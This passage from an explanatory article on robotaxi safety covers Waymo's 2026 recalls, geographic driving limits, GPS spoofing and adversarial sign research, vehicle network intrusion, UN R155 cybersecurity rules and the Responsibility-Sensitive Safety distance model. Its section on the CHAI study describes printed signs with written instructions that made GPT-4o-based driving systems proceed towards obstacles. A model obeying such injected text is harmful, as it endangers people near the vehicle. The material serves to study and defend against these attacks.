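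The other defect led to a crash. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises Waymo's account in recall 26E087. On 8 May, one of the police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

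The car had perceived the officer correctly and obeyed, so a test that ended when it stopped would have recorded a pass. The fault seems to lie in how long the instruction lasted. These two rules give the same result as long as the officer stays in view:

- Stay stopped while an officer is signalling you to stop.
- Once an officer has signalled you to stop, stay stopped until an officer releases you.

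When a bus passes in front of the officer, the first rule lets the car go, while the second keeps it stopped, as the officer intends. To follow the second rule, the software must keep the instruction in memory while the bus blocks the cameras' view of the officer. The hypothetical car described earlier had much the same fault as a car following the first rule. It circled a traffic island because its software kept a blocked exit in memory for only 15 seconds.

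The second rule needs its own condition for when it stops applying. Officers sometimes walk away without waving anybody on, and a car waiting to be released could then block the intersection indefinitely. The car could ask remote assistance after a minute, but a person looking through the same cameras may not see the officer either.

Waymo began sending out an update for this defect in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recall followed on 19 November, the same day as the recall for closed lanes. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

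### Limiting where the cars can go

Waymo first responded to both floods and closed lanes by limiting where and when its cars could drive. On the day of the San Antonio incident, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It did not yet have a permanent fix, and NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall lists the final remedy as not yet supplied. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted freeway driving in the first freeway recall and has stopped all freeway trips in the second.

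The number of times cars enter closed lanes is a product of two quantities:

entries = closures encountered × share of closures the car fails to avoid

Better software reduces the share of closures at which a fleet fails, while a geographic limit reduces the number of closures it meets. If a fleet meets 10,000 freeway closures and fails at 0.1 per cent of them, it enters closed lanes ten times. If the company removes every freeway from the network of lanes that the route search uses, the fleet meets no freeway closures and never enters one, even if its software would fail at half of them.

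Like the limit on operating hours that Austin's school district demanded, a ban on all freeways is a much stronger constraint than a rule about behaviour. To comply, the car needs only its own position and a correct map of which roads are freeways, which rarely changes. The planner has no freeway routes among its options, so even a high penalty for delay cannot make it choose one. An outsider can also check compliance easily, because a single position report from a freeway would prove a breach.

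The limit could still fail if the map mislabels a ramp, if it reaches the fleet late, or if a police detour leads onto a freeway. Engineers can test for most of these ordinary data and communication failures before the car sets out.

Limits that follow temporary conditions are far weaker. To keep cars away from road works and floods, a company needs to know where every crew is working today and where water will collect in the next hour. Detecting these conditions then falls to its operations staff, who can also miss them. If their list contains 95 per cent of the 10,000 closures, the fleet still meets the other 500. These are likely to be the emergency and badly announced ones, which may also be the hardest for a car to recognise. If the fleet fails at 2 per cent of those, it again enters ten closures.

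Waymo's record supports this distinction. Waymo took measures after the Phoenix entries, but seven of its cars entered Bay Area work zones a month later. The flood limits reached the whole fleet on 20 April, yet CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Three more entries occurred three days after the change of 6 November. As one would expect, there have been no reports of similar entries since Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways altogether.

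Koopman drew a similar lesson in June, before the autumn entries. He argued that "tactical operational restrictions are hard to pull off in practice" because unexpected situations keep arising. He counted three failed quick fixes, for school buses, floods and work zones. The school bus case fits his argument poorly because that fix changed the order of precedence in the software and did not restrict where the cars drove. Koopman also objects that each recall followed prominent news stories and several earlier events, but the flood filing lists only one event, and Waymo's safety board decided on that recall four days later. He was right to ask what makes the next quick fix more believable than the last one, and the events of November strengthened the case for asking.

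A geographic limit also leaves the defect in the software, so it will matter again when the limit ends. Until then, the cars use streets instead of freeways. A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph and 45 minutes on streets at an average of 20 mph. The longer trip takes the car past intersections, pedestrians and perhaps school buses. Serious crashes may be less likely at lower speeds, but keeping a Waymo off freeways does not ensure that it obeys every rule on the streets.

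### Waymo's position and the state of the ban

Waymo says that the freeway events caused no collisions or injuries. It told Potter's publication, Motor1, that they were "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with seven cars being involved on one day. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company describing the two November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo also points to its overall crash record. The absence of injuries is evidence in its favor, but 24 entries is a small sample for judging a danger that depends on whether a worker is standing in the lane.

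California's order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo's taxis still run on California's surface streets, including more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company can continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and Engadget reports that it may do this outside California. At the end of November, the ban was still in force and Waymo was still working on its final remedy.

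Test driving alone is unlikely to show whether a new version enters closed lanes much less often. Waymo's fleet entered them 11 times in 40 days in the autumn. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version does so only a tenth as often, Waymo would need about 109 days without a single entry at the same daily amount of freeway driving, even if entries were independent of one another. A test fleet that drove a hundredth as much each day would need 30 years. Waymo will have to rely largely on simulation and staged closures, and the DMV will have to judge whether those resemble the layouts where the cars made mistakes.

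## Forged signals, signs and commands

The Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes misread real cones, and nobody had tried to deceive them. An attacker can cause similar mistakes by falsifying something the car relies on, such as its position, a road sign or a message from the company that runs it. The planner then applies its constraints correctly to a false description of the road. Stricter constraints do not prevent this failure, which occurs at the fifth step of the assumption.

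### False satellite positions

A satellite receiver calculates its position from radio signals that are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of their origin, so an attacker can send a stronger counterfeit that the receiver locks on to, making it report a position the attacker chose. This is called spoofing. Jamming is a cruder attack that only drowns out the real signals.

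Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, tested whether GPS spoofing could send drivers to the wrong destination. A random false position is easy to notice, because the navigation app soon announces a turn where there is no street, so they looked for false positions from which the app's directions would also fit the real streets around the car. In a simulation based on 600 taxi trips in Manhattan and Boston, they found an average of 1,547 possible wrong routes per trip. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 volunteers followed the directions to the wrong place. On real roads they attacked only their own car. Their equipment cost about $223 and had a range of 40 to 50 metres.

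These drivers were people following an app. A self-driving car under the same attack would keep the right destination but plan its route from the wrong starting point. However, the more advanced systems locate the car using both satellites and lidar scans, which they match against a detailed map. If the receiver placed the car two streets away, the buildings in the scans would not line up with those on the map.

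Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested how well this protection works. They used the positioning software from Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, and ran it on recorded sensor data. The software combines its sensors with a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and corrects the prediction whenever a satellite or lidar reading arrives:

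new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

The weight K is between 0 and 1, and it rises as the prediction becomes less certain. Suppose satellite readings have a typical error of 30 cm, and a false one places the car 60 cm too far to the left. If the prediction has a typical error of 10 cm, K is 10² / (10² + 30²) = 0.1, and the estimate moves by 6 cm. If the prediction's typical error has grown to 46 cm, K is about 0.7, and the estimate moves by 42 cm.

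The filter also discards any reading too far from its prediction, but with the usual statistical threshold, the permitted distance grows from 62 cm in the first case to 108 cm in the second. An uncertain filter therefore accepts larger errors and gives them more weight.

Shen and colleagues found that combining sensors usually protects the car. On one recorded drive, even among the strongest attacks, 71 per cent moved the position estimate by less than 50 cm, while a shift of more than 90 cm was needed to take the car off the road. The exceptions came when the filter that combines the sensor readings had an uncertain estimate of the car's position. The estimate then began to follow the false signal, until the filter treated the correct lidar readings as errors and rejected them.

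Across six recorded drives, two-minute attacks that exploited such moments took the car off the road at least 97 per cent of the time and into the oncoming lane at least 91.3 per cent of the time. These figures use the attack settings that worked best on each drive. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent respectively.

No real car left the road in that study, and an attacker would have to follow the target closely while tracking its exact position. Baidu may have changed its software in the six years since, so the percentages are weak evidence about robotaxis today. The study does show that adding a second sensor is not enough protection if the software can end up relying on the wrong one.

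Some older evidence comes from real vehicles. In *Legal Over-the-Air GPS Spoofing*, a 2019 paper from the American research institute SwRI, engineers shifted an automated vehicle's apparent position by up to about ten metres at a time. The vehicle steered the other way to compensate, which could force a lane change or take it off the road. The same year, the security company Regulus said it had made a Tesla slow abruptly and turn off the road in the wrong place, as if it had reached its exit. According to Carrier Management (2019), Regulus had put an antenna on the car's roof, and Tesla dismissed the test as marketing.

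### Checking a position

Recent research has concentrated on detecting the attack. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) compares the distance the car has moved according to GNSS (GPS and similar satellite systems) with the distance according to its own motion sensors. A false position that drifts slowly may look plausible at every reading, but the gap between the two distances grows. On two recorded real-world datasets, the method scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms.

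Even with a score that high, most alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 98 per cent of the minutes in which a car is under attack and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of normal minutes. If a fleet is under attack for one minute in 100,000, it gets about 2,000 false alarms for every real one. A car that stopped at each alarm would stop too often to be useful. It makes more sense for the car to ignore the satellites for a while and navigate by lidar and map, but Shen and colleagues note that lidar matching gets worse in rain or fog and when the map is out of date.

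An attacker can also try to keep the false path consistent with the car's real movements, which would defeat a check on distance. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes comparing the manoeuvres implied by the satellite positions with those seen on camera. A mismatch would reveal a problem, for example if the satellite positions imply a left turn while the camera shows the car going straight. The method was tested with simulated attacks on recorded drives. It cannot detect an attack while the false manoeuvres match the real ones, as they did in the attack on navigation apps. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) describes checking satellite positions against other position sources, a method tested under live spoofing in Norway.

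Authentication is a more direct defence against forged signals. Europe's Galileo satellites can send a cryptographic proof of origin with their navigation data, so a receiver can reject data that an attacker invented. However, the receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which the proof does not cover. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay may still shift that position. Authentication also does not prevent jamming, so the car still needs another way to locate itself.

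### Altered signs

Stickers or printed patterns can make image-recognition software miss a road sign or detect one that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) demonstrated this with speed-limit signs on a commercial system in real driving conditions, while most other experiments used academic software.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the published methods on four production car models from leading brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars' sign-recognition systems in 30 combinations of sign, method and car, and the attack had no effect in 28 of them. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, against an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. But an attack that worked could work every time, so the risk to a vulnerable model can be much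 higher than the average.

One likely reason for the low rate is that once the cars' software has recognised a stop sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the software at every moment when it might recognise the sign, while a single success is enough to make a false sign appear.

If the software remembers each sign it recognises, attacks that hide a real sign become harder and attacks that create a false one become easier. Suppose it gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign on the approach. An attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent probability at each chance must work all ten times, so it succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 10 per cent probability at each chance needs to work just once, so it succeeds with a probability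 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested driver-assistance functions, not robotaxis. A robotaxi may also have the stop sign on its map, which it can use if somebody covers the real one. The map is less useful against a false sign, because a car that ignored every unmapped sign would also drive past temporary signs put up by road crews. Waymo's cars look for temporary stop signs that are missing from the map.

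A safer rule for speed limits is to use the lower of the mapped and displayed limits. A forged high limit then has no effect if the map is right, but a forged low one can still make the car drive very slowly on a fast road.

### Text that a driving model follows

A vision-language model can read, so an attacker may need only a sign with an ordinary written instruction, not a special pattern. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several machines that use such models to make decisions. The attacker could only display a sign and had no access to the car or its computers.

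One target was DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about a camera image before choosing an action. When it used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its model, signs designed for the attack made it choose the attacker's intended action in 81.8 per cent of attempts. The signs worked equally well on images that weren't used to design them. The tests used only images, without a moving car.

The team then tried printed signs on a small robot car with another robot standing in its way. The right decision was to stop. The table gives the share of cases in which the model decided to proceed:

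| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot ahead | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o correctly detected the obstacle and wrote in its reasoning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. The failure came from treating a stranger's text as an instruction with authority.

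Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering out text or training models to resist it, among other defences. But a car has to follow some text, such as "road closed" or "no turn on red". It would have to judge whether a sign is official, and forgers can copy the look of official signs. A filter would also need to handle many languages, since the attack also worked with signs in Chinese and Spanish.

A separate rule that does not depend on language is more promising for part of the problem. A simple obstacle check that could block any plan to drive into an object ahead would have stopped the robot car regardless of the sign. But it could not block every harmful instruction, because a forged detour sign may send the car to the wrong place along a clear, legal road, where it would break no collision or traffic rule.

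GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may respond differently. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vulnerability to text in images varies so much between models that no single defence suits all of them. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that text in the scene can also make a robot's model reason for too long and respond late. None of these experiments used a production car. Waymo uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, but only as one signal among several, so the robot car's results may not apply to its taxis.

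### Intrusion into the car or the company's network

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely break into a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, a production car with a human driver. They got in through Uconnect, the car's internet-connected entertainment system, and their control ranged from taking over that system to shutting off the engine, SecurityWeek reported.

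Some Uconnect systems had services open to other devices on the Sprint mobile network, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that publishes warnings about software flaws. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. *NHTSA Recall #15V461000* describes a network-side measure, which might not have covered every vehicle, and a software update to close the other ways in. The company said that no one had ever unlawfully hacked its vehicles remotely in the real world (The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*).

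An intruder with that kind of access to a self-driving car would not have to deceive the planner, because commands that reach the engine or brakes by another path are not checked against the planner's constraints. The usual defence is to keep the entertainment and communication systems on a separate network from steering and braking, with a gateway that lets only a few kinds of message pass between them. But the gateway can have flaws, and a robotaxi can't cut the connection completely because it needs to receive destinations, map changes, software updates and remote assistance.

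Someone who broke into the company's network could use those ordinary channels to send a new destination in the correct format, and the car would drive there carefully and lawfully. Digital signatures let the car check that a message came from the company's system and that nobody altered it on the way. But a signature does not prove that the content is right, so a dishonest employee, or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account, may be able to send a false command with a valid signature.

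Waymo's safety chief told the US Senate in February 2026 that "you cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely". SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* points out that this leaves open whether an attacker could tamper with the guidance remote assistants send. Waymo also says its cars can reject suggestions from remote staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

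The ability to reject a remote assistant's suggestion is a safeguard when the car has good information of its own, but a much weaker one when the car requests help because it is unsure. In Austin, a Waymo that had requested help because it was unsure passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No". A forged answer would presumably have had the same effect. Confirmation by a second assistant would help only if the attacker could not forge that answer too.

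Senator Markey's office considers Waymo's use of remote assistants in the Philippines an added security risk, and found no other major operator that uses overseas staff. Outsiders can't easily judge such risks. For example, the truck developer Aurora told the senator that parts of its cybersecurity architecture were highly sensitive commercial information.

### What the cybersecurity rules require

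The main international rule is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle standards in Europe and beyond. Before a manufacturer can sell a type of vehicle under the regulation, it needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures by which it finds, treats and monitors risks. It also needs approval of the vehicle type itself, for which it must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, put protections in place and test them. The approval authority then tests a sample of those protections. After that, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

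An annex to the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including forged satellite messages, staff misuse of company servers, and ways around the separation between a vehicle's networks. Against forged messages, the annex requires the vehicle to "verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". A car cannot cryptographically verify ordinary civilian GPS signals, but the regulation allows for this by requiring another suitable protection where the listed one is not sufficient. In practice, this could be a cross-check between sensors.

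The annex does not mention altered road signs or written instructions aimed at a camera. Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk", so a careful manufacturer would include both. But the regulation sets no minimum level of resistance and no limit on how far a false signal may move a car's estimated position. Two approved vehicles could therefore differ a good deal in how easily an attacker can mislead them.

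ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, supplies much of the method. Engineers identify what needs protecting, work out how an attacker might reach it, rate the likely harm and the difficulty of the attack, and decide how to treat each risk. They repeat this throughout the vehicle's life. The standard does not prescribe particular technologies. The UN regulation mentions it only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. But manufacturers widely use it to meet the regulation, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by VicOne, which sells vehicle security products.

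The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States has not joined the agreement behind it, so Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis there do not need this approval.

### Whether anyone has attacked a robotaxi in service

There is no well-documented public case in which a forged position, an altered sign, a written instruction or a network intrusion sent a robotaxi in passenger service to the wrong place or made it break a traffic rule. Mike Johns asked whether somebody had hacked his car as it circled the Scottsdale parking lot, but Waymo attributed the circling to a software fault.

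In the incident closest to an attack, a San Francisco prankster got 50 Waymos ordered to the same street, according to Fortune (2026). The prank required no forgery. The cars were apparently responding to ordinary ride requests, so authentication would not have stopped them, but a limit on how many cars the dispatch software sends to one street might have.

In March 2026, Autogo began a commercial driverless robotaxi service in Abu Dhabi while the Iran war was disrupting satellite navigation in the region (The National, 2026). Autogo had prepared its cars for the problem. Region-wide interference is a good test of whether a car can manage without satellites, but it reveals little about whether the car would notice a false position tailored to its route.

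The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. A successful attack could look like a routing fault, and the car's log might record the false position as the true one. To tell an attack from a fault, investigators would need the trip logs and the raw satellite, lidar and camera data from before the software combined them. The UN regulation requires manufacturers to keep data for this kind of analysis, but their yearly reports go to the approval authority, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish those reports.

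## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a distance rule with a proof

Engineers can sometimes prove that a car will keep a rule if its inputs are correct, though a false input can defeat any constraint. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the rules and gave a proof that a car following them does not cause collisions. Engadget reported in *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* (2017) that the model "sets a hard rule" on the commands a car may give.

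The model starts from five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to yield.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based these rules on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Software cannot check "reasonable care", so they translated the rules into minimum distances and limits on acceleration.

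### The minimum following distance

For two cars in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + a·ρ)² / (2·bmin) − vf² / (2·bmax)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols mean:

- vr: the speed of the rear car, which has to keep the distance
- vf: the speed of the front car
- ρ (rho): the response time, or delay before the rear car starts to brake
- a: the hardest the rear car may accelerate during that delay
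- bmin: the least braking the rear car will apply after the delay
- bmax: the hardest the front car is expected to brake

The formula compares how far each car travels before it stops, in the worst case. Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s (56 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s².

1. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25² / 16 = 39.1 metres.
2. The rear car accelerates for half a second before it responds. It covers 12.5 + 0.4 = 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 m/s.
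3. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 26.5² / 8 = 87.8 metres.
4. It has travelled 100.7 metres, which is 61.6 metres more than the front car. It must therefore start at least 61.6 metres behind.

Only the stopping points matter here because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, the gap shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest at the end.

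### What caution costs

The answer depends heavily on the assumed values. In this table, both cars are still driving at 25 m/s, and each row changes one value from the example:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 61.6 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 100.7 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 85.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 32.3 m |

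The rear car can't measure how hard the front car is able to brake, so its software has to assume a limit. If that limit is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may not stop in time. In the worst case, it hits the stopped car at about 7.9 m/s, or 18 mph. This can happen even if the planner follows the distance rule exactly, because the proof applies only when the front car brakes no harder than assumed.

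A higher bmax covers more of the cars on the road but requires a longer following distance, so a lane carries fewer cars. With cars five metres long travelling at 25 m/s, a lane carries about 1,350 cars an hour at a distance of 61.6 metres and 1,210 at 69.4 metres. The two-second rule that Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* recommends as a shortcut for human drivers gives 50 metres and about 1,640 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameter values, because those values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

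Delay also increases the minimum distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. If the connection added 0.2 seconds to the response time in the example, the minimum distance would grow by more than nine metres.

### The proper response

When the gap falls below the minimum, the situation is "dangerous" in the model's terms, and the rear car must make a "proper response":

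- For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a.
- After that, it must brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.
- If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must not start.

In RSS, the hard constraint applies to how the car responds to a short gap, not to the gap itself. So when another driver cuts in, the planner always has a permitted plan as long as the car can brake at bmin.

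The model also has a minimum sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, so cars in neighbouring lanes may drive side by side. If one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop moving sideways, and the other does not have to brake at once. If the drifting car keeps going, the fifth rule requires the other to brake or swerve, provided this breaks none of its obligations to anyone else.

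Oncoming cars must both brake. With the example's values for each car, two cars approaching each other at 25 m/s would need about 201 metres between them.

In heavy traffic, the car works out its response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit. The definitions were chosen so that these responses don't conflict. For example, a front car doesn't have to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind, because it might then have to speed up and brake at the same time.

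### How the proof works

The proof that a rear car never hits the car in front uses induction, which means showing that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and the cars do not collide while it stays safe. At the moment the gap falls below the minimum, it is still just long enough for the worst case, because the formula defines the minimum that way. The rear car then makes its proper response and either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the front car. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe before setting off again. Both outcomes lead back to a safe gap, so the same argument covers every later dangerous moment.

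In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that the distance is sufficient for cars driving in the same direction or towards each other, and that any shorter distance allows a collision in the worst case. They left sideways movement to future work.

### What the proof guarantees

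The basic result is that a car making the proper response will not hit the car ahead, as long as that car brakes no harder than bmax and does not reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules. Other people will break them, so a car that complies can still be in a crash. No car can rule this out, because it may be boxed in on a busy motorway when a neighbouring car swerves into it.

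The proof also takes the positions and speeds of other road users as given. Shashua, in *The Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) Formal Model toward Safety Guarantees*, a conference talk, argued that planning errors can therefore be kept out of tests based on mileage. That leaves perception errors. The 2017 paper aims for no more than one dangerous perception error in a billion hours, using three independent subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a given kind of dangerous error with probability p, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most

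6 × c × p²

Here c measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, which meets the target. If c is 1,000 because the same fog or unusual object tends to make two subsystems fail at once, the bound is 600 times the target. The guarantee for the whole car therefore depends on a statistical claim about its sensors that the proof does not establish.

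The proof also does not show that the car obeys traffic law. In RSS, a red light only determines who has priority. A car that ran one at an empty junction with a clear view would endanger nobody and break none of the model's rules. The same paper gives 110 per cent of the speed limit as an example of a speed the planner might aim for. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the fifth rule requires a car to swerve around a sudden obstacle if it safely can, even if this means breaking traffic laws about lane lines or shoulders. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* also argues that following the letter of the law does not ensure low risk.

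RSS does even less to ensure that the car reaches its destination. Following the desired route is a soft constraint, one term in the planner's reward along with comfort and speed, so a car could obey every RSS rule without ever arriving.

### Using the rules as a filter

The rules do not depend on how a planner chooses its trajectory, so a developer can use them as a filter on any planner, including a neural network, like the red-light checker described earlier. The filter calculates the lengthwise and sideways distances to each road user. If a situation is dangerous, the filter limits the car's movements to the proper response, which may mean replacing the planner's trajectory.

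Strauss and Mitsch note that Mobileye has based its own self-driving car on RSS. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts the model to a braking system that supervises a human driver.

Learned planners have the most to gain from a filter. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public research on such planners offers better benchmark scores rather than formal guarantees. According to the survey, practical systems will probably need something that monitors or constrains the network while the car is driving.

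Strauss and Mitsch tested a monitor derived directly from their proof. In their simulation, a rear car with a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash that followed. Most other tests of filters use different rules, so they are evidence about the general method rather than the RSS formula.

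In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a simple layer of rules to check its decisions. The layer cut collisions by 95 per cent compared with the planner alone. The team also used the system to drive a real car in downtown San Francisco.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) compares one driving network with and without a rule-based guard. The network's weights stayed the same, so the guard accounts for the difference. These are the shares of unfamiliar routes on which the car had a collision:

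| Collision with | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Fixed parts of the scene | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Vehicles | 4.7% | 3.3% |

The guard also raised the share of routes completed successfully by 10.6 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but a car that hits a pedestrian on 3 per cent of its routes is still far from safe. On familiar routes, the network already drove well, so the guard had little to correct and could only hinder it.

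*Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a supervisor with hand-set limits on speed, position and time to a learned parking system in a simulated parking lot. Failures fell from 57 to 9 in 384 attempts. The nine remaining failures occurred even though the supervisor used the simulator's own coordinates, which are better position data than a real car would have. Gao and colleagues state that their results do not establish a formal guarantee.

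*Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields* (2025) reports no crashes in 100 simulated episodes in either light or moderate traffic. In light traffic, cars with the filter were on average 2.4 per cent faster than cars without it, so a filter need not slow traffic. But with only 100 episodes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

Many production cars already have a simpler filter, automatic emergency braking. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares it with a safety shield in 20 simulated arrangements of pedestrians. In one illustrated case, the shield acted earlier and braked more gently. That could matter for traffic behind, since a filter that waits until the last moment can only brake harshly.

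### Criticisms and Mobileye's replies

Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded and helped write the most detailed criticism. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that the formula can give too short a distance when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a truck that can manage only 4 m/s², with both travelling at 25 m/s and the other values as before. The car would stop well short of the truck's stopping point, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the car gains 0.9 metres on the truck during its response time and another 1.5 metres before it becomes the slower vehicle, so it needs to start at least 2.4 metres behind to avoid a collision.

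The original proof is correct under its assumption that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. A programmer who used the formula without that condition would have a rule that permits a crash. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for cases where the assumption does not hold.

Their broader objection, which is harder to resolve, is that the formula requires knowing how hard both vehicles can brake, and this depends on tyres, brake temperature, slope and the road surface under each wheel. With both cars at 25 m/s, their table gives a minimum distance of 40.5 metres when the rear car can brake at 5.9 m/s² and the front car at up to 9.8 m/s². If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.5 m/s², the minimum rises to 695 metres. Keeping only 40.5 metres would be dangerous on ice, but a car that always kept 695 metres would be useless in ordinary traffic.

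Even correct values can become wrong during braking. The front car may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it, or it may swerve and reveal a stationary car just ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle the second case by letting a driver assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance, though many drivers don't.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many smaller domains, such as flat, dry road or possible ice on a hill. Each has its own braking limits, and the proof holds within that domain. The car then has to recognise which domain it is in, which moves part of the problem from the planner to perception. This is still an improvement, because when the car can't determine whether there is ice, it can use the more cautious distance.

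Mobileye has also faced the charge that RSS is designed to protect manufacturers from liability. Its *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* denies this and says that properly engineered cars could cause a thousand times fewer collisions than human drivers. However, the strength of a promise not to cause collisions depends on how "cause" is defined. The 2017 paper allows a car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run into the road. Under that assumption, a car could hit a child in circumstances like those in Santa Monica and bear no responsibility in the model.

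Koopman and colleagues point out that the opposite assumption, that every parked vehicle hides a child about to run out, would bring traffic to a standstill. They suggest making the car more cautious when there are signs of danger, such as a ball rolling into the street. This is sensible, but society has to decide how much risk to accept near a row of parked cars, because a proof cannot determine that.

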